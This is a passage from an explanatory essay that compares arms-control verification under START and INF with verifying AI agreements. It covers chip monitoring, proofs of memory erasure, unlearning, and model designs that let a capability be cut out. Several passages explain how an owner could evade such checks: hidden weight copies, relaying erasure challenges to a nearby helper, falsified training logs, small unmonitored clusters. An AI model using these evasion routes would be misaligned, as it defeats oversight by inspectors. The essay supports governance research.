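The display period has to be longer than the likely gap between clear satellite passes. START I set it at 90 days for silos and bombers, and New START shortened it to 60.

We can estimate the effect of that change by assuming, for illustration, that a satellite passes over the site once a week and that each pass has a 30 percent chance of a clear sky. If a crew cleared the wreckage within a day, the satellite would have a one-in-seven chance of passing in time. Allowing for clouds, the other country would get its picture only about 4 percent of the time.

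The satellite makes 12 weekly passes in 90 days. It misses the wreckage only if the sky is cloudy on all 12, which has a probability of 0.7¹², or about 1.4 percent. In 60 days it makes eight passes, and the probability that all eight are cloudy is 0.7⁸, or about 5.8 percent. The shorter display makes a complete miss about four times as likely, but the satellite still has about a 94 percent chance of seeing the wreckage at least once.

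The weather matters more than the length of the display:

| Chance of clear sky on each pass | All 8 passes fail (60 days) | All 12 passes fail (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 28% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

These figures are based on each pass being independent of the others, but cloud can persist for weeks in winter, which makes a long run of failures more likely.

The real risk was probably lower. Radar satellites can make images at night and through cloud. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the American radar satellite of the time, Lacrosse, could make out details between two and ten feet across, which was enough to detect every type of weapon START limited. Its calculations imply that a satellite 500 kilometres up could in theory see a given place every day. One pass a week is therefore a cautious assumption, although a satellite has many other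 places to photograph.

Leaving scrap in the desert for three months was a very cheap substitute for constant surveillance. If owners had been free to clear wreckage away at once, the other country would have needed to watch almost continuously. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that this would take about 32 radar satellites in orbits 500 kilometres up, or about 15 at twice that height. The United States was then thought to have two or three working imaging satellites, and the larger fleets would have added $5 billion to $15 billion a year to its spending.

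The display periods were cheap partly because both governments already had satellites. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that one advanced American imaging satellite cost $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion, including the launch. It did not count this as a cost of the treaties, because intelligence agencies were already collecting most of the necessary pictures for other reasons. A country without its own satellites would have gained much less from another country displaying its scrap.

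Under START I, a bomber's display period could end early if inspectors examined the pieces. But the other country decided whether to send inspectors, and it had little reason to pay for a trip to see one aircraft that its satellites could photograph.

### When is destruction final enough?

A country that wants a destroyed weapon back can restore the old one or build a new one, and it will presumably choose whichever is cheaper. Cutting a weapon up makes it more expensive to restore. Once restoring it would cost at least as much as building a new one, the destruction is final enough, and more cutting achieves nothing because the owner would build a new one anyway.

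The same test can be written in terms of R, the cost of restoring a weapon, and N, the cost of building a new one. Getting a weapon back costs the smaller of the two, and destruction raises only R. (For an AI model, R would be the cost of relearning.) Once R reaches N, building a new weapon costs no more than restoring the old one, so the destruction is worth only as much as the limits and checks on new weapons.

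Both costs should include time and the risk of being caught. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a verifiable treaty as a web of provisions that deter cheating, make it more complicated and expensive, or reveal it sooner. A secret factory costs more than an open one, so inspections can raise N even when inspectors find nothing.

The American INF missiles passed this test easily. The General Accounting Office's *INF Treaty* (1988) reported that the United States had spent $2.6 billion on the Pershing II programme and $3.45 billion on the ground-launched cruise missile by the end of fiscal year 1987. Divided among the missiles the treaty required it to destroy, that is about $10.5 million for each Pershing II and $7.8 million for each cruise missile. A second batch would have cost less, since these totals include development. But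 nobody could restore a burned and crushed rocket motor, so a country that wanted another Pershing II would have had to build one. Destroying a missile cost about 1 or 2 percent of what the United States had paid for it.

The converted B-52Hs fail by a wide margin. Albon reported an Air Force estimate that restoring one would cost about $150,000, so the $692 million price of one new B-21 would pay to restore about 4,600 of them.

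The comparison is not exact, because the B-21 is a new aircraft, while the B-52Hs were already flying and only had to regain their nuclear role. But even if a new bomber cost a hundredth as much, restoring a B-52H would still be about 46 times cheaper. These aircraft stayed out of the nuclear force because of the treaty and its inspections, and the cost of restoring them was almost no obstacle.

The test is harder to apply to the B-52Gs whose tails were cut off at Davis-Monthan, because nobody makes B-52s any more. Repairing one might cost less than buying a B-21, and then the single cut required by New START would fail a strict reading of the test. It makes more sense to compare repair with the cheapest other way to get an equally useful bomber, which would be to restore a converted B-52H.

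### Paying for checks on new weapons

Watching the old weapons being destroyed cost much less than checking that nobody was building replacements. The Congressional Budget Office made these estimates of the costs to the United States, in 1990 dollars:

| Activity | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying American weapons | $55–135 million | $260–1,090 million |
| Watching Soviet weapons being destroyed | $15–30 million | $10–50 million |
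| Setting up posts at factory gates in both countries | $150–160 million | $70–450 million |
| Running those posts, per year | $30–50 million | $80–210 million |

The START figures are less certain, because the negotiators had not settled the details. They assume four or five posts in each country.

For the INF Treaty, the American post at Votkinsk alone would have cost $45 million to $50 million to set up and $10 million to $20 million a year to run. Over the 13 years the treaty allowed, the total would have been $175 million to $310 million, roughly ten times the cost of watching all the Soviet eliminations. Inspectors need to watch an elimination only once, but they have to keep watching a factory because it could start making missiles again in any year.

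Verifying eliminations also cost less because they took place at a few declared sites, which the owner could prepare in advance. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that preparing many hundreds of American sites for possible Soviet inspections could cost tens of billions of dollars, whereas a few dozen might cost only a few hundred million. It considered unlimited inspections at any time and place impractical because of this cost and the secrets they would expose.

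New weapons were easier to police under a complete ban than under a ceiling. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if a type of missile is legal, the crews, depots and vehicles that serve it can also serve undeclared missiles of the same type. If the whole type is banned, a cheater must build a secret support system. If inspectors also visited the places where legal missiles were made, stored and repaired, a cheater would need separate sites for each stage, and satellites might spot any of them.

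Destroying silo and submarine missiles would have achieved little under START I, because the owner could legally have replaced them. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a Soviet planner who wanted extra missiles for a sudden breakout could stockpile legal ones more cheaply than hide illegal ones. Destroying silos made more sense, because it is hard to dig new ones unnoticed.

Under New START, a new silo counted toward a country's total once its door was installed and closed, and a new nuclear bomber counted once its airframe left the assembly building, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A country could therefore replace a bomber it had cut up, but the replacement would count as soon as it was outdoors. A country also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, which helped the other side's satellites follow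 it.

### Cheap to check, expensive to carry out

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States would spend more than 20 times as much on destroying its own weapons under START as on watching the Soviet Union destroy its weapons. Missile submarines account for much of the difference. The office expected each one to cost $10 million to $20 million to cut up, compared with $10,000 to $250,000 for other weapons. It thought the treaty might affect 25 to 30 submarines, which would cost $250 million to $600 million in total. Yet submarines were among the cheapest weapons to check, because a satellite could confirm the work without inspectors.

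The United States would have retired many of these weapons soon even without a treaty. But the Congressional Budget Office thought the country would probably not have blown up the silos, cut up the bombers or removed the submarines' missile sections, so the office counted these expenses among the treaty's costs.

Destruction can also waste things that have other uses. The Congressional Budget Office suggested retired missiles might launch small satellites and valued them at $5 million to $20 million each for that purpose. It put the possible benefit at between zero and $4 billion. The lower end seems more realistic, because the United States needed only about ten small launch rockets a year and the office expected most of the missiles to become unreliable before anyone could use them.

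These costs were still small next to the possible savings. The same study estimated that START and a parallel treaty on conventional forces in Europe would together reduce American defence spending by at least $9 billion a year, though some of those cuts might have happened anyway as the Soviet threat declined.

Inspectors can easily see rocket fuel burning, but the smoke can pollute the air that people nearby breathe. The Army tested the method at Pueblo, Colorado, at the end of May 1988, just before the INF Treaty took effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket Motor Burned to Test Demolition Site*, a Pershing II motor burned for 56 seconds and sent a brownish plume over about 50 pollution monitors that the state health department had set out. Bad weather had delayed the test since 20 May. If it had been delayed past the end of the month, the burn would have counted as an elimination,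 requiring 30 days' notice and Soviet witnesses. The newspaper reported no local protests, and the Army went on to burn Pershing IIs at Pueblo.

Local opposition stopped a project at Votkinsk, where American inspectors had monitored the missile plant. The United States had agreed to help Russia build a facility to burn the propellant from dismantled rocket motors and destroy the casings and canisters to START's requirements. It was first planned for Perm, but environmental concerns there led to the move to Votkinsk in February 1998. People in the surrounding Udmurt Republic also objected, and in 2003 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that Russia had stopped the project because it could not obtain the land. By then the Pentagon had spent $99.7 million on design and early construction. Without adjusting for inflation, that was about twice the Congressional Budget Office's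 highest estimate of the cost of monitoring all the Soviet eliminations under START.

The Inspector General also reported that another American-funded plant, for disposing of liquid propellant, would go unused because Russia said it had burned the fuel in commercial space launches. The plant would have disposed of the fuel at a loss. START I allowed alternatives to burning solid propellant, which are useful when people living nearby object to the smoke, as long as inspectors can still check the empty casing.

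## Does the comparison hold for AI models?

Several researchers have asked what AI agreements could borrow from arms treaties, but most of their work is about computer chips, not models. One of the first detailed studies was Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI.

Baker looked at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system of checks in wide use had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had some. In Iraq, for example, international inspectors working under one of the weaker systems missed a secret bomb programme in buildings next to the facilities they were visiting.

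This history made Baker cautiously optimistic about agreements on training large AI models. Baker expected the difficulties to be mostly ones that countries had managed before, provided that they first developed affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited inspection system that they could tighten later. But Baker also noted that nuclear inspectors never had to examine software, so the treaties offer no obvious precedent for checking code or models.

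Later researchers have mostly continued to focus on chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that several favour controlling hardware because software is hard to verify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests that future AI treaties might emulate START.

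### Weights and weapons

The features that made missiles and bombers cheap to check are mostly missing from weights, but chips have some of them:

| Question | Missile or bomber | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a second one cost? | About as much as the first | Almost nothing | About as much as the first |
| Can an outsider see the damage? | Often by satellite | No | Yes, from close up |
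| Can the owner remove the secrets first? | Yes | No | Mostly, by wiping the memory |
| Can the other side count them? | Yes, at declared sites | No | Roughly |

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Its owner could copy the file, delete the original in front of inspectors, and still have the model. INF inspectors could subtract a destroyed SS-20 from the declared stock because each missile was a single object. A count of model files would mean little, since the owner could make another copy at any time.

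Removing a capability usually leaves no outward sign either. Unlearning changes the values of some weights but not necessarily their number, so the file can stay the same size, and an inspector who opened it would see a long list of numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspections rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas methods for interpreting the inside of a neural network do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

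A developer cannot remove a model's secrets before inspectors arrive, as a missile's owner could, because the numbers inspectors would want to examine are the same ones a rival would want to steal. Openly released models avoid this problem, since anyone can examine them, but anyone can also keep a copy, so nobody can withdraw them.

### Chips as launchers

A model needs chips roughly as a missile needs a launcher. It cannot run without them, and developers need thousands to train the largest models.

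Few companies can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies supply their high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre.

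Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help identify only large data centres. Researchers often measure computing power by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

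The most detailed proposal for counting chips is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft repeatedly cites the INF and START treaties as precedents.

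Under the draft, countries would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The smallest data centres that satellites can reliably find are about 600 times larger than the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that small clusters would be hard to locate, and would also rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

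Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip would also count as a working one until officials had supervised and certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. START I treated an empty silo in much the same way. But Scher and colleagues leave the method of destruction to a future annex, so the draft doesn't yet specify a physical step like the cut behind an SS-20 launcher's rear axle.

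Inspectors could also guard the data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes START's factory-gate posts as a model and proposes that countries jointly monitor the fences and gates, so that nobody can carry chips out. It rates this as highly feasible within two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise considers on-site inspections possible now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. However, model weights can still leave through a network cable.

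Destroying chips limits how much training a country can do, but it does not remove a capability from any model. It also does less to stop people from running models they already have. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach. But eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with several hundred billion weights at one byte each. A group that had kept a forbidden model could run it for a few users on a cluster that monitors would not be looking for.

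Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, deal with data centres that use thousands of chips for months. They describe six ways to check such work:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

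Engineers have reportedly yet to build or seriously test many of the technical methods for establishing which model a data centre has trained or is running. Even if these methods worked, inspectors would need a separate test to find out whether that model lacked a particular capability.

### Proving that a memory is empty

Computer scientists have a way to check that a device has wiped its memory, called a proof of secure erasure. Perito and Tsudik introduced it in 2010 for cheap internet-connected devices that might contain malicious software. The inspector makes the device fill its memory with something else, which leaves no room for the old contents. A simple version by Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, works like this:

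1. The inspector sends the device enough fresh random data to fill its memory.
2. The device stores the data over whatever was there before.
3. The inspector asks for blocks of the data, chosen at random.
4. The device has to return each block correctly and within a time limit.

The data must be random so that the device cannot compress it, and fresh so that the device cannot prepare answers in advance.

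Suppose the memory holds 1,000 blocks and the owner secretly keeps a file that takes up 100 of them. The device can then store only 900 of the random blocks, so it has a 90 percent chance of answering each question. Its chance of answering r questions in a row is 0.9ʳ, which is about 12 percent for 20 questions and about 0.06 percent for 71.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives a similar example for a device with eight kilobytes of memory. After 71 questions, the inspector can conclude that the device has erased 90 percent of its memory, with at most a one in 1,000 chance that a cheating device would have passed. This guarantee is weaker than the one from the simple calculation because it also covers cleverer ways of cheating than leaving out whole blocks.

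Smaller files are harder to catch. A device that hides a file in 1 percent of its memory has a 49 percent chance of passing 71 questions, and the inspector would need to ask about 690 to reduce that chance to one in 1,000. One percent of a 1,000-gigabyte drive is 10 gigabytes, enough for a model with five billion weights at two bytes each.

A dishonest device could also avoid erasing anything by passing the random data to another computer, forwarding each question to it and relaying the answers. Earlier protocols therefore required inspectors to cut the device off, for example by jamming its signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead time each reply. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so an answer that arrives within a microsecond cannot have come from a helper more than 150 metres away. In a data centre the helper could be in the next rack, so inspectors would probably still have to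 disconnect the machine.

Gil-Pons and colleagues tried seven erasure protocols on three small devices, and erasure could take several seconds on the slower ones. The largest device had about 440 kilobytes of memory, and a 1,000-gigabyte drive holds more than two million times as much. The researchers also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent data destruction, which has to withstand analysis in a forensic laboratory. Inspectors might prefer to see a drive shredded if it had held dangerous model weights.

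Even a perfect proof of erasure shows only that one device no longer holds the weights. If the owner had copied them to another drive beforehand, the proof would still be valid. INF inspectors could not see hidden missiles either, but a hidden SS-20 would have been only one missile, whereas a hidden copy of a model could be used to replace every copy they had seen erased.

### Deleting a model and removing a capability

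Deleting a whole model resembles eliminating a missile, provided no copy survives. Restoring the model would then mean training it again, which costs about as much as building a new one, so the deletion is as final as burning a Pershing II. If even one copy survives, restoring the model costs almost nothing.

The cost of training a replacement is also likely to fall. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous capability, so a deletion that was hard enough to reverse one year might be too easy to reverse a few years later.

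Many models can no longer be deleted. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They accept that preventing people from using the released ones is not feasible. Their draft instead bans training existing models further with more than 10²³ operations, but relearning a removed capability might take far fewer.

Removing one capability from a model that stays in use resembles conversion. As with the B-52Hs, inspectors would have to keep returning in case the owner reversed the change. Converting a B-52H left no unconverted original, but unlearning can create a new file and leave the old one intact. To convert a model verifiably, a developer would also have to eliminate every copy of the original.

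A developer might offer its training records as evidence. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes a method that logs the weights, data and update rule at each training step to show that the developer did not train on the data it was supposed to remove. But a developer that controls the log can swap entries and still produce a record that passes verification.

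### Is the comparison worth making?

According to Hatz's review, critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies play a large part in developing it, and countries disagree about how dangerous it is. The United States and the Soviet Union owned their missiles and could order their destruction, but no government could do the same with a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The comparison could do harm if it led officials to accept a supervised deletion as proof that a model was gone.

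Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because it is worth learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Some of the history may also apply directly to AI. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had all grown out of weaker ones, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar start for AI, with methods that governments would first use to enforce American export controls and could later adapt for international agreements. One method uses how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers to estimate its location, much as Bursuc and colleagues use timing to rule out a distant helper.

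The comparison is therefore fairly good for chips and poor for weights, at least as a guide to destroying them. The most useful lesson for weights may come from Hickey's 2024 study of the INF Treaty, which, as Hatz reports, argued that permitted and restricted AI systems need to be technically distinguishable. A model that has lost a capability is even harder to tell apart from one that still has it than the SS-25 was from the SS-20, unless the developer designs the two to differ.

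## Can a model be built so that a capability can be cut out?

START I could specify where to cut a bomber because every bomber it covered before the B-2 had a tail in a known place. But when an AI model is trained in the usual way, each training example can change almost any of the weights, so nobody knows in advance where the model will store what it learns about viruses or explosives. Some researchers have tried to build models in which particular data affect only particular weights, so that a developer can remove those weights later.

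### Retraining one part of a model

The early work was about privacy. European law can require a company to erase a person's data, but deleting a record does not undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it. The surest remedy is to train the whole model again without the record, which is expensive. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper method called SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

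1. Divide the training data at random into separate sets, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let no information pass between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save a copy of the model before adding each slice.
4. To answer a question, run all the models and take a majority vote.
5. To delete a record, go back to the copy saved just before the slice that contains it, and retrain that one model from there.

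Suppose a company has a million records in 20 shards of 50,000. To delete one record, it retrains one model on 50,000 records, which is a twentieth of the work of starting again. Dividing the shard into R slices reduces the average work to 2/3 + 1/(3R) of retraining the whole shard, so with 50 slices it is equivalent to retraining on about 34,000 records.

The saving shrinks quickly as the number of records to delete grows, because they fall in different shards. If K records are scattered at random over S shards, the company can expect to retrain on about 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ of its data. With 20 shards, that share is 5 percent for one record, 64 percent for 20 records and 95 percent for 60.

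A capability probably depends on thousands of documents, so random shards would be useless for removing it. The developer would have to put all the relevant documents in the same shard. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest, for privacy, grouping the records of people likely to ask for deletion. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) comes closer to removing a capability, since it adapts SISA to make an image classifier forget a whole category of pictures.

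SISA worked well on easy tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues retrained 4.63 times faster than they could have from scratch after eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster after 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times faster after 39 deletions. Top-five accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct label is among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19 percentage points because each small model was trained on too few pictures of each category.

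The researchers reduced such losses by starting from a model already trained on public data. With ten shards, the gap in top-five accuracy on another image dataset fell below one percentage point. But the shards then cover only the later training, so anything the model learned from the public data remains. A language model learns from a far wider mix of material than an image classifier, so splitting its data into isolated shards would probably hurt its performance even more.

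SISA guarantees that the retrained model is one the company could have produced if it had never held the record. Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the company is honest, but an arms inspector could not assume that. SISA also leaves the company with saved copies of its models from every stage of training.

### Controlling which weights learn what

Gradient routing keeps a single model but controls which of its weights each piece of training data can change. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block or weaken some of these adjustments, depending on the text. To remove a subject, they use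 three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to certain layers of the model. (A neuron is a small unit that computes one number from its inputs.)
2. Train the model from scratch. When the text concerns the unwanted subject, reduce or even reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that the extra ones do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train the model briefly on acceptable text to repair the damage.

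Researchers tried gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total, as the unwanted ones. When they had labelled all of these stories, leaving them out of the training data worked better than gradient routing. When they had labelled only some, gradient routing removed more of the capability than leaving out the labelled ones did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text they routed.

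Gradient routing can cope with missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They demonstrated it in a model with 303 million weights by routing the word "California" to one position in the model's internal signal. Afterwards "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also strongly associated with that position, although nobody had routed them there. They argue that once the chosen part of the model has learned something about a subject, it helps to predict unlabelled text on that subject. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about it.

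Their largest test used a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. At first, deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text slightly more than its predictions of hazardous biology papers.

The cut became selective only after repair. The researchers trained the model for 32 steps on web text and then, to see whether the knowledge would return, on two of the biology papers. Afterward, its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.182 above the original level on biology papers and 0.032 above it on web text. The model gave the correct next token about 17 percent less probability than it originally had in biology papers, and about 3 percent less in web text. The difference is real, but the model had clearly not lost its knowledge of biology.

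Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to a behaviour instead of a subject. In a game on a five-by-five grid, they trained a program to reach two kinds of square, one wanted and one unwanted, and routed what it learned about each kind to a separate module. They could then steer the program by relying on the wanted module. With labels for 5 percent of the squares, it did about as well as programs trained by other methods with six times as many labels. The game is very simple, but the experiment is relevant because many worrying capabilities, such as deceiving people, are behaviours that do not correspond to a particular set of documents.

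### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. Several of them work at Anthropic, and Shilov was in its fellowship programme. The method works like this:

1. Before training, reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. (Attention heads let the model draw on earlier parts of the text.)
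2. Sort the training text into three groups: text labelled as being on the subject, text that is clearly on other subjects, and everything else.
3. For text on the subject, run the whole model but update only the reserved weights.
4. For text clearly on other subjects, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. For everything else, train as usual.
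6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The 2024 method blocked the gradient partway through the calculation, which also distorted the updates to other weights. The new method calculates every update normally and then discards the unwanted ones. Step 4 should make the final cut less damaging.

To measure how much knowledge leaked into the other weights, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7 percent. If they had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish, the leakage would have been 100 percent by definition, because the model would have learned normally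 from everything the filter missed.

Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent even when up to 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, which is direct evidence of absorption.

A more realistic test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. The aim was to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They compared the result with two filters, a weak one that left out biology articles and a strict one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much computing an ordinary model would have needed to perform as well, as a share of a full training run:

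| Subject | Selective masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (lower is better) | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 95% | 110% | 115% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general knowledge because they were trained with the same amount of computing on fewer subjects. Masking removed the most biology. It kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter, but much less than the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues still think the trade-off favours masking, because the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given level of general performance. This advantage would matter most if even a little remaining knowledge of the subject were dangerous. They got similar results when they removed military history and warfare instead.

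An inspector with access to the file could easily confirm that the reserved weights were all zero. That evidence is much closer to a bomber's missing tail than anything ordinary unlearning leaves behind, although the inspector could not tell from the zeros whether the biology knowledge had ever been in those weights.

The developer also has the complete model from before the cut. Shilov and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a company could give the complete version to trusted medical researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. With their standard settings, the complete version was poor at biology, performing like an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the computing. Looser settings raised that to 70 percent, but the reduced version then kept more biology, equivalent to 12 percent instead of 1.

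### Experts that can be left out

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them to use for each token. Developers usually train all the experts together on all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained them separately, so that organizations could contribute to a model without handing over their data and could withdraw later. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, used these steps:

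1. Train a model on public data and freeze its weights.
2. Give each data owner a copy. The owner adds a second expert beside the public one and trains only that expert, along with the few numbers that tell the router when to use it.
3. Combine the experts from all the owners into one model, and put their router entries together.
4. To withdraw an owner's data, delete that owner's expert and its router entry. The model needs no further training.

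No other part of the model has learned from the owner's data, so the deletion removes the data's influence completely. SISA offers a similar guarantee, but the company has to retrain part of its model for each deletion.

The largest FlexOlmo model has 37 billion weights and eight experts. One expert learned from public web pages, and the others from news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The researchers assembled these collections to stand in for private ones. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on most other tasks changed little.

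That result is less impressive if the goal is to remove a capability. The public model was trained on web pages with the news articles taken out, and it still scored 76.0 on the news-writing test, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. Taking out the news expert therefore guarantees that the model no longer uses those articles, but the model may still be able to write news.

Mathematics would have been a more revealing test, because the public model scored only 8.2 in it and the full model scored 48.5. Even then, some mathematical ability might survive in other experts. A model trained further on educational texts alone scored 13.6 in mathematics, presumably because textbooks contain some mathematics.

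Separate experts also depend heavily on correct labels. Cloud and colleagues tested an earlier design of this kind, called DEMix, on their forest stories. Deleting the forest expert worked only when they had labelled every forest story, because otherwise the general expert learned about forests from the unlabelled ones. The design suits data with a clear owner better than knowledge scattered across the internet.

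Keeping the experts separate somewhat reduced performance. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks. An ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on all the same data averaged 51.5, but needed about twice as much computing. When Shi and colleagues trained the ordinary model with as much computing as FlexOlmo and half the data, it averaged 46.3.

### Never training on the material

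A developer can avoid the need for a cut by keeping the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, using text relevant to biological weapons as their example. Their filter works in stages:

1. Search every document for technical terms taken from about 24,000 biology papers. Keep any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90 percent of the total.
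2. Have a small language model judge the remaining documents, and discard those it rates as too close to dangerous biology.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. Even with both stages, the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

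The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that did not show them a list of possible answers. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers found no apparent loss of ability in other subjects. The filtered models were also much harder to teach the material than models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it had never learned, although the person using it could do the same. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

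| Design | Largest model in these tests | Effect of unlabelled text on the subject | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Image classifier | Stays in whichever shards contain it | Up to 19 points of accuracy on ImageNet |
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion weights | The chosen neurons absorb part of it | Worse predictions on other text |
| Selective masking | 0.25 billion weights | 0.5–2% leaks, in the 64-million-weight model | About 5% of training computing |
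| Separate experts | 37 billion weights | Other experts learn from it | About 4 points compared with joint training at twice the computing |
| Filtering | 6.9 billion weights | The model learns from it normally | Under 1% of training computing |

Filtering seems best when the developer can identify nearly all the dangerous text and nobody needs a version with the capability. It is cheap, it has worked in a model 27 times the size of the largest one used for selective masking, and it never gives the developer a complete version to hide. But an inspector would have to check hundreds of millions of training documents instead of a block of weights. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none had published exactly what they removed or how they judged the results.

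Masking makes more sense when labels are poor. Shilov and colleagues expect poor labels to become a bigger problem for filtering, because larger models can learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

### Does knowledge have a place in an ordinary model?

If ordinary training already kept subjects apart, a developer could find the neurons to remove afterwards and would not need a special design. Most researchers who study the inside of neural networks have doubted that it does, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

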